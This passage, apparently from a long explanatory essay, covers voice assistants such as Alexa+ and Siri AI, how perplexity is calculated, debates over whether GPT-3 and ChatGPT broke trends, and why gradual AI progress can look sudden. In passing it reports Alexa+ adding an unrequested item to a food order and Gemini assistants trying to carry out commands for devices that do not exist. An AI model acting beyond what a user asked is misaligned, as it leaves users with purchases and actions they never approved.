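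Speed is another reason to prefer the old method. Storyboard18's *Amazon auto-upgrades Echo devices to Alexa Plus, leaving users divided* describes complaints that the new assistant was slower even to turn on a light. VirasoroVirtual's *Alexa Plus* (2026), which summarizes a year-long home test, reports that the delay for answers and timers fell from 10–15 seconds in 2025 to 3–5 seconds. That is a large improvement, but it is still slow for setting a timer.

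The comparison is somewhat unfair to Alexa+, though. As The Verge notes, the old assistants were dependable only if the user named each device precisely. Long-time owners had learned which phrases worked, and they tested the new assistant on those phrases. A newcomer who said "it's dark in here" to the old Alexa would have succeeded much less often. None of these reviewers counted failures on a fixed list of commands, so their reviews don't show how much reliability was lost.

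One solution is to keep both methods. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, uses its ordinary command software for simple requests and can pass others to a language model. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) explains that the two can now share recent commands. If the command software has just handled "Add milk to my shopping list", the language model can work out what "Add rice" means. Google similarly used a tightly constrained version of its Gemini model to control the home and a freer one for conversation.

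### How people received Alexa+

Opinions of Alexa+ depend largely on what people wanted from it. Mint's *Amazon Alexa+ review*, from India, was favourable. It found that users could ask follow-up questions without repeating the word "Alexa", and that the assistant switched between English and Hindi and generally understood both a nine-year-old and a 70-year-old. mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) complained that Amazon had spoiled precisely what used to work. The reviewer had used the old Alexa for years to control lights, timers and the radio, and switched the new one off after a week.

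Alexa+ struggled with longer errands. In the year-long test that VirasoroVirtual summarises, it could lock a door, turn off the lights, lower the thermostat and start a robot vacuum cleaner in response to a single sentence. But it added an unrequested item to a food order, and after trying to book an electrician for ten minutes, it advised the user to phone instead. It still couldn't reliably make coffee with a Bosch machine. This may well be the machine The Verge described, in which case the two reports are not independent.

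According to Storyboard18, Amazon upgraded some devices to Alexa+ automatically, and owners who disliked it had to say "Alexa, exit Alexa+" to return to the old version. The number of devices running Alexa+ is therefore a poor measure of how many people chose it.

### Siri AI

Apple presented a Siri based on language models in 2024 and then postponed it repeatedly. SlashGear's *We Tried The New Siri Beta* (2026) reports that the company paid $250 million to unhappy customers who had bought iPhones for the new assistant. Bonifacic (2026) covered Apple's June 2026 announcement of Siri AI under the headline *Apple reintroduces the AI-powered Siri it announced at WWDC 2024*.

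Apple built five models for Siri AI and its other AI features in collaboration with Google. The smallest has 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and runs on the phone, while the most capable runs on servers and handles complex reasoning and tasks that need several tools. IDC (2026), a market research firm, explains that Apple trained the models on its own data but refined four of the five using the output of Google's Gemini. Other software on the device connects the models to an index of the user's messages, emails and photos, and to actions inside apps. Siri AI can therefore respond to a request for a hotel confirmation number by finding an old email, a task that no list of intents would have included.

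Pixel Envy tried the requests from the 2010 demonstration on an early test version in June 2026, having done the same with an earlier Siri in 2018:

| Request | Earlier Siri | Siri AI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A romantic Italian restaurant near my office | confused by "near my office" | answered correctly |
| A table for two at a named restaurant | usually an error message | no booking, but offered a calendar entry or a phone call |
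| What's happening this weekend around here? | took it for a question about the news, then searched the web | listed the user's own appointments and an event from an email |

It even made sense of "Take me drunk I'm home", but gave driving directions. Pixel Envy judged Siri AI better than any earlier version from Apple and "almost as good as the original 2010 demo".

This was one person's test on one phone, and the company had chosen the original requests to show its app at its best. Still, Siri AI understood the restaurant request and failed because it had no way to make the booking. An assistant's usefulness depends on its connections to other services as well as its grasp of language, and those connections can get worse while its grasp of language improves.

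Other testers also found that Siri had clearly improved but still had gaps. In Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better?*, the reviewer turned on a 7:30 alarm, asked what other alarms were set around that time, and then said to turn those on as well. Siri AI kept track, and it also accepted a correction when it picked the wrong bank payment from the user's messages. But it said it had no record of calls from someone who had rung several times in recent weeks. SlashGear's reviewer had many failures but more successes, and thought the beta roughly matched what Apple had shown in 2024. After the release in September, the technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests and was impressed, according to Christoffel.

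In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) considers Apple's models well behind those of its competitors and would still use ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions. But Siri AI comes with the phone, has access to the owner's personal information and can act inside apps. An assistant can thus be a big advance for its users without any advance in language models. Many people could not use Siri AI at first, because Apple left it out of iPhones in the European Union and out of China entirely, and it worked only in English until Apple added more languages on 26 October.

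### From speech to speech

Most assistants so far have passed each request through a series of programs, each of which can add errors. If a speech recogniser gets 95% of requests right and the next program correctly interprets 95% of those, about 90% come through both stages correctly. A transcript also leaves out tone of voice, so "fine" looks the same whether the speaker is pleased or furious.

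Researchers first shortened the chain by going straight from sound to intent and slots. Such a system has to learn from recordings labelled with their meaning, and there were few of these. *Speech-language Pre-training* had only 4,439 training recordings from ATIS, and another collection, of commands for smart homes and assistants, had just 77 speakers and 31 intents. The paper's model was first trained on speech and text so that it needed fewer labelled recordings for the task itself.

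Newer models also produce the reply as sound. In one common design, software divides speech into short pieces and replaces each with a code from a fixed list. The model learns to predict the next code, much as a language model predicts the next word, and a decoder turns the predicted codes back into sound. Such a model can respond to hesitation or laughter, which a transcript would lose, and it can start replying before a separate recogniser would have finished. GPT-Live also listens while it speaks. Because there may be no intermediate transcript, developers have a harder time finding out whether an assistant that did the wrong thing misheard the request or misunderstood it.

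Apple uses one model for both dictation and Siri's new voices on its more powerful devices. The model has 20 billion parameters, too many for a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps them in storage and loads only the 1 to 4 billion that a request needs. In Apple's own tests, people preferred the new dictation in 44.7% of comparisons and the old in 17.6%. Listeners rated the new voice 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the old one. Apple presents dictation and the voice as separate features, so these scores measure improvements to parts of an assistant, not to direct speech-to-speech conversation.

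## Language models and chat systems, and whether they broke the trend

The basic job of the language models in Alexa+ and Siri AI is to estimate what word comes next, as it was for Tangora's trigram model in the 1980s. Perplexity measures how well a model does this, whatever technique it uses, so it can track progress from word counts to chat systems. GPT-3, the 2020 model that ChatGPT grew out of, was between one and just over three years ahead of the trend on the best-known test. ChatGPT itself used little new technique in 2022, but it brought language models to the public very quickly. In early 2026, OpenAI's figures began to improve about seven times faster.

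### How to calculate perplexity

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate perplexity. For each word in a text, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that word, given the words before it. The average of these numbers is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity.

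Here are invented probabilities for "wake me tomorrow at six", starting after "wake":

| Next word | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| me | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| tomorrow | 1/10 | 2.30 |
| at | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| six | 1/5 | 1.61 |

The four numbers add up to 5.99, so the log-perplexity is 5.99 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.50 and the perplexity is e^1.50 ≈ 4.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely words. No model can reach a perfect score of 1 on real text, because some words are unpredictable. The user here could just as well have wanted to get up at seven. Nobody knows exactly what the lowest possible perplexity is.

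Modern models predict tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, and the way a model divides the text affects its score. Suppose another model treats "at six" as one token and gives it a probability of 1/20. It has predicted the sentence just as well, but the same 5.99 is now spread over three tokens, so the perplexity rises to 7.4. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same text, divided in the same way.

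### From word counts to transformers

An n-gram model like Tangora's treats every word as unrelated to every other. Training it on many examples of "send the report" doesn't improve its predictions for "send the memo". In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described a neural language model that represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts the lists during training. Words that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists, so what the model learns about "report" also improves its predictions for "memo". The model still uses only a fixed number of preceding words.

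Recurrent networks removed that limit. They read one word at a time and update a running summary of the text, stored as another list of numbers. After "the keys to the cabinet in the hall", the summary may still record that the subject was plural, so the network can give "are" a higher probability than "is". In practice, the early networks soon lost such details. A 1997 version called the LSTM added gates, multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the summary survives each step. After 20 words, a gate of 0.9 leaves 12% of a detail, while a gate of 0.99 leaves 82%.

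In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, which dispenses with the running summary. At each word, the network computes a score for every word so far and turns the scores into weights that add up to 100%. Take "I put the lamp in the case and locked it". If, at "it", the network gives "case" a score of 3 and "lamp" a score of 1, and the other words hardly matter, the weights are:

- case: e³ ÷ (e³ + e¹) ≈ 88%
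- lamp: e¹ ÷ (e³ + e¹) ≈ 12%

The network then mixes information from the two words in those proportions. It can use a word 500 places back as easily as the previous one. A transformer can also process every word of a training passage at once, which suits graphics processors, while a recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next. This practical advantage probably mattered more. It let developers train much larger models on much more text.

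### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's first GPT, from June 2018, was a transformer with 117 million parameters, and it needed further training for each task. GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from eight million web pages. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* calls it arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. GPT-2 could also attempt tasks without further training. If a user put "TL;DR:" after an article, it would write a summary, though usually a poor one.

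In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models' loss fell along a smooth curve as computing power increased, by about 11% for each tenfold increase. GPT-3, which OpenAI described that May, was a bet that the curve would continue. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and nearly the same design.

With GPT-3, users could now teach a model a task inside the prompt. If they typed a few English words with their French translations, and then one more English word, GPT-3 would usually translate it. The model's parameters stayed the same, so this required no training in the usual sense. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64% right without examples and 71% with them. A developer could now try out a new interface by writing a paragraph, whereas the air-travel systems had needed thousands of labelled sentences.

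### GPT-3's lead on the Penn Treebank

The longest series of comparable scores comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989. The usual version has about 930,000 words for training, 82,000 for testing and a vocabulary of 10,000. These were some of the leading results:

| Date | Model | Perplexity | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | five-word n-grams, smoothed | 141.2 | Treebank |
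| 2012 | recurrent network combined with n-grams | 92.0 | Treebank |
| September 2014 | 38 LSTMs, averaged | 68.7 | Treebank |
| September 2018 | LSTM that keeps learning during the test | 46.5 | Treebank |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 35.8 | web pages |
| April 2019 | transformer based on Google's BERT | 31.3 | books, Wikipedia and Treebank |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 20.5 | web pages, books and Wikipedia |

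From September 2014 to September 2018, perplexity fell by about 9.3% a year. At that rate, the drop from 31.3 to 20.5 would have taken 4.3 years. It took 13 months, so GPT-3 was just over three years early. But the two records of 2019 had already made the trend steeper. Measured from September 2014 to April 2019, the annual fall is 15.8%. At that rate, the same drop would have taken 2.5 years, and GPT-3 was only 1.4 years early.

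Both figures are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. In 20 months, the three transformers together put the field almost seven years ahead of the trend up to 2018, which would not have reached 20.5 until early 2027. This looks more like an acceleration than a single jump, because the lead came from several records in a row.

Differences in training data make even these figures doubtful. Until 2018 the competing models learned only from the Treebank's own articles, so their scores showed how much a design could learn from less than a million words. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not trained on the Treebank's training set but on billions of words of other text, which accounts for part of their lead. OpenAI also cleaned up oddities in the test texts before scoring GPT-2, and estimated that this improved perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points across its tests. But old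 newspaper articles were less likely than newer test material to appear in text collected from the web, which is why OpenAI kept the Treebank for GPT-3 and dropped several newer tests.

### The argument between Barnett and Gwern

In November 2021 Matthew Barnett, who studies AI forecasting, used a chart of Treebank scores in an online debate about whether AI would advance gradually. He thought GPT-3 was a discontinuity but not a very shocking one, because ordinary progress would have reached the same level in about one or two more years. His estimate agrees with the calculation that includes the 2019 records. He suspected the model had impressed people mainly because OpenAI was good at marketing.

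The pseudonymous writer Gwern, an early believer in very large models, disagreed with nearly all of this. OpenAI had put a paper online with almost no marketing, and many of the first readers found it disappointing. Gwern thought GPT-3 mattered because the trend had continued when most experts expected that simply making models larger would stop working. A trend consists of many S-shaped curves, one for each technique, and progress stops if no new technique arrives as an old one levels off. Gwern's example was the board game Go, where programs based on the older method of random search had stalled well below the human champions and were still there in 2021. AlphaGo beat the champions by adding neural networks, so it would be misleading to say that it merely continued the older programs' trend.

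Gwern also objected that perplexity doesn't show which abilities will appear. Bits per character, a closely related measure, doesn't explain why a model scoring 0.80 should be useful when one at 0.90 is nearly useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. Gwern argued that someone with a perplexity chart could predict where the line would go next, but not when a model would be able to break into computers, learn from a few examples, solve well-known reasoning tests or support a company worth billions. The line might be smooth only because it averages hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs, and researchers had picked this measure out of thousands after seeing that it worked. Gwern also asked who had predicted GPT-3's abilities in 2018, if they were so predictable.

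Barnett withdrew the word "marketing" and narrowed the claim to say only that a model with roughly GPT-3's measured performance was predictable, whatever its importance. Nobody could be shown to have forecast the model's particular abilities, but Barnett thought this would count against gradualists only if they had forecast something else. Barnett also found it a little suspicious that the abilities said to jump were always hard to measure. Researchers do study how perplexity relates to other scores. In January 2020, for example, Google's developers found that as the perplexity of their chatbot Meena fell, people's ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were rose almost in a straight line. Barnett invited critics to choose any such measure, predict a jump in it and bet on the prediction.

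Barnett had the stronger argument about size, since every reasonable version of the calculation gives a lead of a few years. But Meena's ratings are averages over many conversations, and Gwern was asking about particular abilities. Given a few examples, GPT-3 got essentially all two-digit additions right, while the next-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half right. Researchers dispute how many such leaps are real and how many result from the scoring method, but in either case no one could have predicted this one from the Treebank chart.

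OpenAI has relied on perplexity for years, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. He expects new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's current test, but doesn't know what they will be.

### Instruction training and human feedback

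GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued the user's text instead of carrying out requests. When OpenAI's researchers typed "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", it produced similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. This was a reasonable prediction, because such a line might well come from a list of exercises.

Google's researchers reported in 2021 that training a model on about 60 existing datasets, rewritten as instructions, made it better at following instructions for other kinds of task. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from early 2022, added human judgement in three stages. First, contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, they ranked several of the model's replies to the same prompt, and a second model learned to give each reply a score that matched their preferences. It used this formula:

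P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. When they chose B, training moved the two scores closer together or reversed them. In the last stage, the language model wrote replies to new prompts, the scoring model rated them, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it could learn to produce strange text that the scoring model overrated.

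People preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Training the large model on human feedback took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

None of this work was meant to make the model better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss, measured after the first stage of training, does not depend on what developers do afterwards. A perplexity chart therefore omits the step that did most to make GPT-3 something an ordinary person could talk to. Kaplan led the 2020 study of loss and computing power and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

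### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, having trained it with the same feedback method but slightly different data. Trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training early that year. ELIZA had already let people hold typed conversations with a computer.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were "not particularly innovative", though OpenAI had put them together well, and that Google, Meta and about half a dozen start-ups had very similar technology. LeCun worked for a competitor that had recently been embarrassed by its own language model. Meta had released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and took the public version down after three days because it made up facts.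 But Jan Leike, who had worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, said much the same as LeCun, telling *MIT Technology Review* that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year.

There is little sign of a jump in measured performance either. OpenAI's announcement contained sample conversations and a list of weaknesses but no benchmark scores. Later tests give a rough idea of what the model could do. The evaluation group METR rates models by how long their programming tasks would take a person, and Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results:

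| Model | Released | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Even so, GPT-3.5, the model that made chat systems famous, was by far the weakest in the table. Its improvement over what developers were already using was much smaller than the improvements later models made.

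Usefulness is harder to judge. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 professionals did short writing tasks such as press releases and reports. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. But no group used GPT-3, so the experiment can't show how much of this benefit was new in November 2022. ChatGPT was less helpful on the programmers' site Stack Overflow, which banned answers written by it within a week of the launch because so many looked plausible but were wrong.

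The clearest change was easier access to the technology. OpenAI had let selected developers use GPT-3 since June 2020, and by March 2021 more than 300 apps were using it and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021. Members of the public could then open an account, but the web page was designed for programmers, the most capable model cost two cents for roughly 750 words after the free trial, and good results required some skill in writing prompts. ChatGPT was free, took plain requests and kept track of the conversation.

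ChatGPT had a million users after five days. The bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023, though OpenAI didn't report 100 million weekly users until that November. There are no earlier user numbers for chat systems from which to calculate a trend, but going from a developers' tool to a mass product in two months was sudden by any ordinary standard. The best explanation is that the models were already good enough, and that instruction training, a simple web page and free access removed the remaining obstacles at the same time.

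User growth has not closely followed the models' later progress. Weekly users doubled to 800 million in the eight months to October 2025, then rose by only half, to 1.2 billion, over roughly the next year, even though OpenAI's pretraining improved fastest in that year.

### Pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of its own program code that it keeps out of the training data. The figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the models of late 2026. When OpenAI gave its open mathematical problems to a model that scored about 0.76, the model began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki proposed that AI companies use such figures to agree on limits to how fast they develop stronger models.

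In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. In their fit, which excluded OpenAI's best internal model, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This looks like an acceleration because the drop came from several models in a row. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. The improvement began with GPT-5.3 and continued through GPT-6.2, and the internal model is better still. At METR's two rates, each additional year would put OpenAI about six more years ahead of its old trend.

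But nine months is a short time, and the old trend may have been unusually slow. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to train larger base models successfully for two years and then caught up all at once. The bend on METR's chart coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition. On this account, OpenAI solved its training problems, applied its accumulated research and then used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

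The scores give gw some support. According to thezvi, GPT-5.5, one of the models after the bend, did about as well as GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI had released in February 2025. Part of the steep line therefore only regains ground that OpenAI had already reached once. To see how much this matters, one can take GPT-4.5's 0.876 as the previous record and ask how early the model at 0.76 was, if it dates from November 2026:

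| Trend taken from | Annual fall in log-perplexity | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, by release date | 0.051 | about 0.5 |
| METR's line up to early 2026 | 0.022 | about 3.5 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 0.017 | about 5 |

Whether OpenAI is ahead of schedule depends almost entirely on whether the baseline includes the large drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If it does, OpenAI is roughly on schedule after a long delay; otherwise, its lead is about as large as the gains that transformers brought on the Penn Treebank.

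The flat stretch could also be partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer system has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so an uncorrected chart would hide some of the progress in 2024, but this would not explain the fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that OpenAI's way of measuring produced the shape of the whole curve. thezvi doubts this but notes that there is little test text. The recent figures are supported by an outside result from Microsoft, which ran its MAI-2 model on the same text with the same tokens, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

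During the flat years, the models still became much more capable. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures from Kaplan's post, which compares pretraining loss with an index of ability that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 is far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140.

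Abilities therefore seem to have accelerated earlier than pretraining did, and for a different reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures around the time of the first reasoning models, such as o1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Several changes came within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so it is hard to say which was responsible. The fourth measure showed a single steady trend. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on such conditions.

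OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, which fits gw's account fairly well. It gives AI's own work a smaller share of the credit, but says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If the acceleration came mainly from a backlog, it should fade as OpenAI uses the backlog up. Pachocki thinks it could conceivably grow instead, with AI producing an avalanche of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. The curve alone may not show which is happening, because progress in log-perplexity will also slow as models approach the unknown floor, even if each small gain then brings a larger improvement in ability.

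## How gradual improvement can look sudden

ChatGPT took the public by surprise, although the models behind it had been improving for years. Steady progress can look abrupt when a task requires many steps in a row to go right, when people ignore an interface until it works better than the alternative, when some other obstacle keeps a technology out of use, or when a test counts near misses as failures. Some of these explanations have much better evidence than others.

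### Chained steps

Booking a flight by voice might take five turns of conversation, and one mistake can ruin the booking. If an assistant handles each turn correctly 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes 0.7⁵, or 17%, of bookings. At 95% per turn it completes 77%, and at 99% it completes 95%. An engineer testing single turns would see solid progress from 70% to 95%, while a customer would see an assistant that usually failed begin to succeed most of the time.

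In longer tasks, success stays near zero for longer and then rises more steeply:

| Success per turn | Five turns | Twenty turns |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round. They ask how many steps a system can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to one half:

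steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(success per step)

If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely show in a test of single steps, therefore allows tasks ten times as long.

Real conversations follow this pattern only roughly. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested voice agents on calls in which they had to record details such as names and email addresses exactly. On calls with three details, the agents got 75% of the details right, but got all three right in only 53% of the calls. If mistakes had been independent, 42% of the calls would have been fully correct (0.75³), so mistakes tended to fall in the same calls, perhaps because some voices were harder for the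 agents than others. In a related comparison, the software checked each detail and let the agent try again. The share of correct details rose from 78% to 86%, and the share of fully correct calls rose more, from 64% to 82%, though this comparison was preliminary.

Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best one's success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. When they planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors. Reasoning models avoided this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

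For longer tasks, Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent's risk of failure might be the same for every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. The tasks it completes 80% of the time would then be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on, but proves that such data can't show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. The five-turn calculation explains why small gains can matter so much, but it can't predict how much they will matter for a particular assistant.

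### Thresholds of usefulness

People also compare an interface with whatever they already use. In an invented example, someone who types 40 words a minute needs 150 seconds for a 100-word letter. Dictating it takes 50 seconds, plus ten seconds to correct each wrong word. Dictation is therefore slower than typing with 12 errors (170 seconds) but faster with eight (130 seconds). If errors fall by 10% a year, going from 12 to eight takes just under four years, and dictation becomes the faster choice without any jump in accuracy. Real users differ, however. Someone who types 60 words a minute would have to wait for an error rate below 5%, so adoption would spread out over several years unless something else led everyone to switch at once.

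An interface can also become harder to use as it improves. At a 2006 workshop, Mike Phillips presented a curve of usability against flexibility, which Moore reproduced ten years later. Callers to a rigid telephone menu know what to say. Extra flexibility helps until users can no longer tell what the system will accept, and then usability drops sharply, a drop known as the habitability gap. Moore compares the curve to the "uncanny valley", in which robots become more appealing as they look more human, then repellent when they look almost human. On the far side of such a valley, a little more flexibility would make the system much easier to use, and users would see a sudden improvement.

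The curve is not based on measurements, but there is evidence for the drop. PLANES users gave up on questions that the program could have answered, and most people who tried early phone assistants did not go on to use them daily. In *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces* (2019), Moore adds that owners of voice devices fell back on set phrases and a few uses that worked for them. Language models have not removed the problem. In *MIST* (2026), a test of smart-home assistants, three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models each failed more than 70% of the time to point out that a requested device didn't exist, and often tried to carry out the command anyway. Users of such an assistant would have trouble learning its limits.

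In 2016, Moore proposed matching the whole system to its weakest part. For example, an assistant with poor understanding should have a robotic voice, because a human voice leads users to expect human abilities.

#### Moore's all-or-nothing argument

Moore then asked whether even a well-matched system could hold a conversation, or whether spoken language is all-or-nothing. Moore argued that when people talk, each works out what the other knows and intends, including what the other thinks of them. They can do this because they have similar bodies and experiences and share much of a culture. A machine lacks this common ground and has no comparable model of the user's mind. If language depends on both, it may be all-or-nothing, and a partly capable machine could sustain a useful conversation only on a narrow subject with experienced users. Moore suggested that a general-purpose talking machine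 might be as impossible as a vehicle that travels faster than light.

Moore called this conclusion preliminary and offered counterexamples. Adults talk successfully with small children, native speakers with foreigners, and people with dogs. These cases weaken the argument more than Moore allowed, since a dog has far less than half a language. But Moore was still pessimistic eight months before ChatGPT was released. *Whither the Priors for (Vocal) Interactivity?* (2022) argued that accurate speech recognition and clear synthetic voices had not made conversation with robots natural, and that neither user practice nor deep learning for the robot would solve the underlying problem.

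Chat systems are strong evidence against a limit in principle, because people use ChatGPT on almost any subject without first learning which sentences it accepts. Before language models could do this, people already found more limited systems useful, including AT&T's five-word telephone service, dictation software and hundreds of apps built on GPT-3, though none of these could converse freely. These earlier systems count against a possible defense of the argument, which is that language models crossed the line from nothing to all and suddenly became popular, as the theory predicts.

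A better defence is that Moore was writing about speech, whereas ChatGPT's first users communicated with it in text. Speech still lags behind text. In *τ-Voice* (2026), which tests whether agents can carry out users' requests, GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks in text. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean sound and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents. Neither this test nor Ray and Barres's included GPT-Live, so the gap may now be smaller.

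Much of the trouble with speech seems to come from transcription errors rather than from a missing model of the user's mind. Reviewers for Ray and Barres blamed the agent for 81 failed calls and classed 42 of them as transcription errors. A text agent completed all 200 of the same tasks. One result does fit Moore's account, though. When three of the agents checked a wrong detail with the simulated caller, they ended up with the right one only 24% to 37% of the time, even though the caller corrected them and spelled accurately. Moore had stressed that people adjust to each other when a conversation goes wrong, and voice agents are still bad at this.

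### A requirement on another dimension

A technology can improve for years without affecting a record if it doesn't meet some other requirement for setting that record. Grace gives the example of the fastest passenger crossing of the Atlantic. Ships held that record until 1919, and liners had been getting slightly faster for about 80 years. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed the fastest liners averaged by about 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles.

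Aeroplanes grew faster for the next 16 years, but this progress did not show in the transatlantic record because they could not yet fly that far. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the fastest liner. By AI Impacts' measure, the record jumped by more than a century of earlier progress. The size of the jump depended on how much faster than liners aeroplanes had become by the time they had the range to cross. Grace notes that someone who watched the separate trends in rockets and aeroplanes could have foreseen a similar jump when missiles first reached intercontinental range.

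Slow processing kept continuous dictation software off the market until 1997, much as short range kept aeroplanes out of the transatlantic speed record. But the new programs were probably not much faster to use than the best of those that required pauses between words, so there was no jump in speed like the one aeroplanes produced.

ChatGPT is a better example of gradual improvement that looked sudden, because it removed the obstacles that had kept most people away from GPT-3. Developers had seen each of GPT-3's successors as it was released, but most of the public saw two and a half years of improvement at once when they first opened ChatGPT, so the improvement seemed larger to them than to developers.

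### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argued that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models didn't show this rise until they reached 68 billion parameters.

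"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) lists abilities found in larger models but not in smaller ones, including following instructions, which is important for an interface. In one experiment, training on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. But another team soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design, so the size threshold was not fixed.

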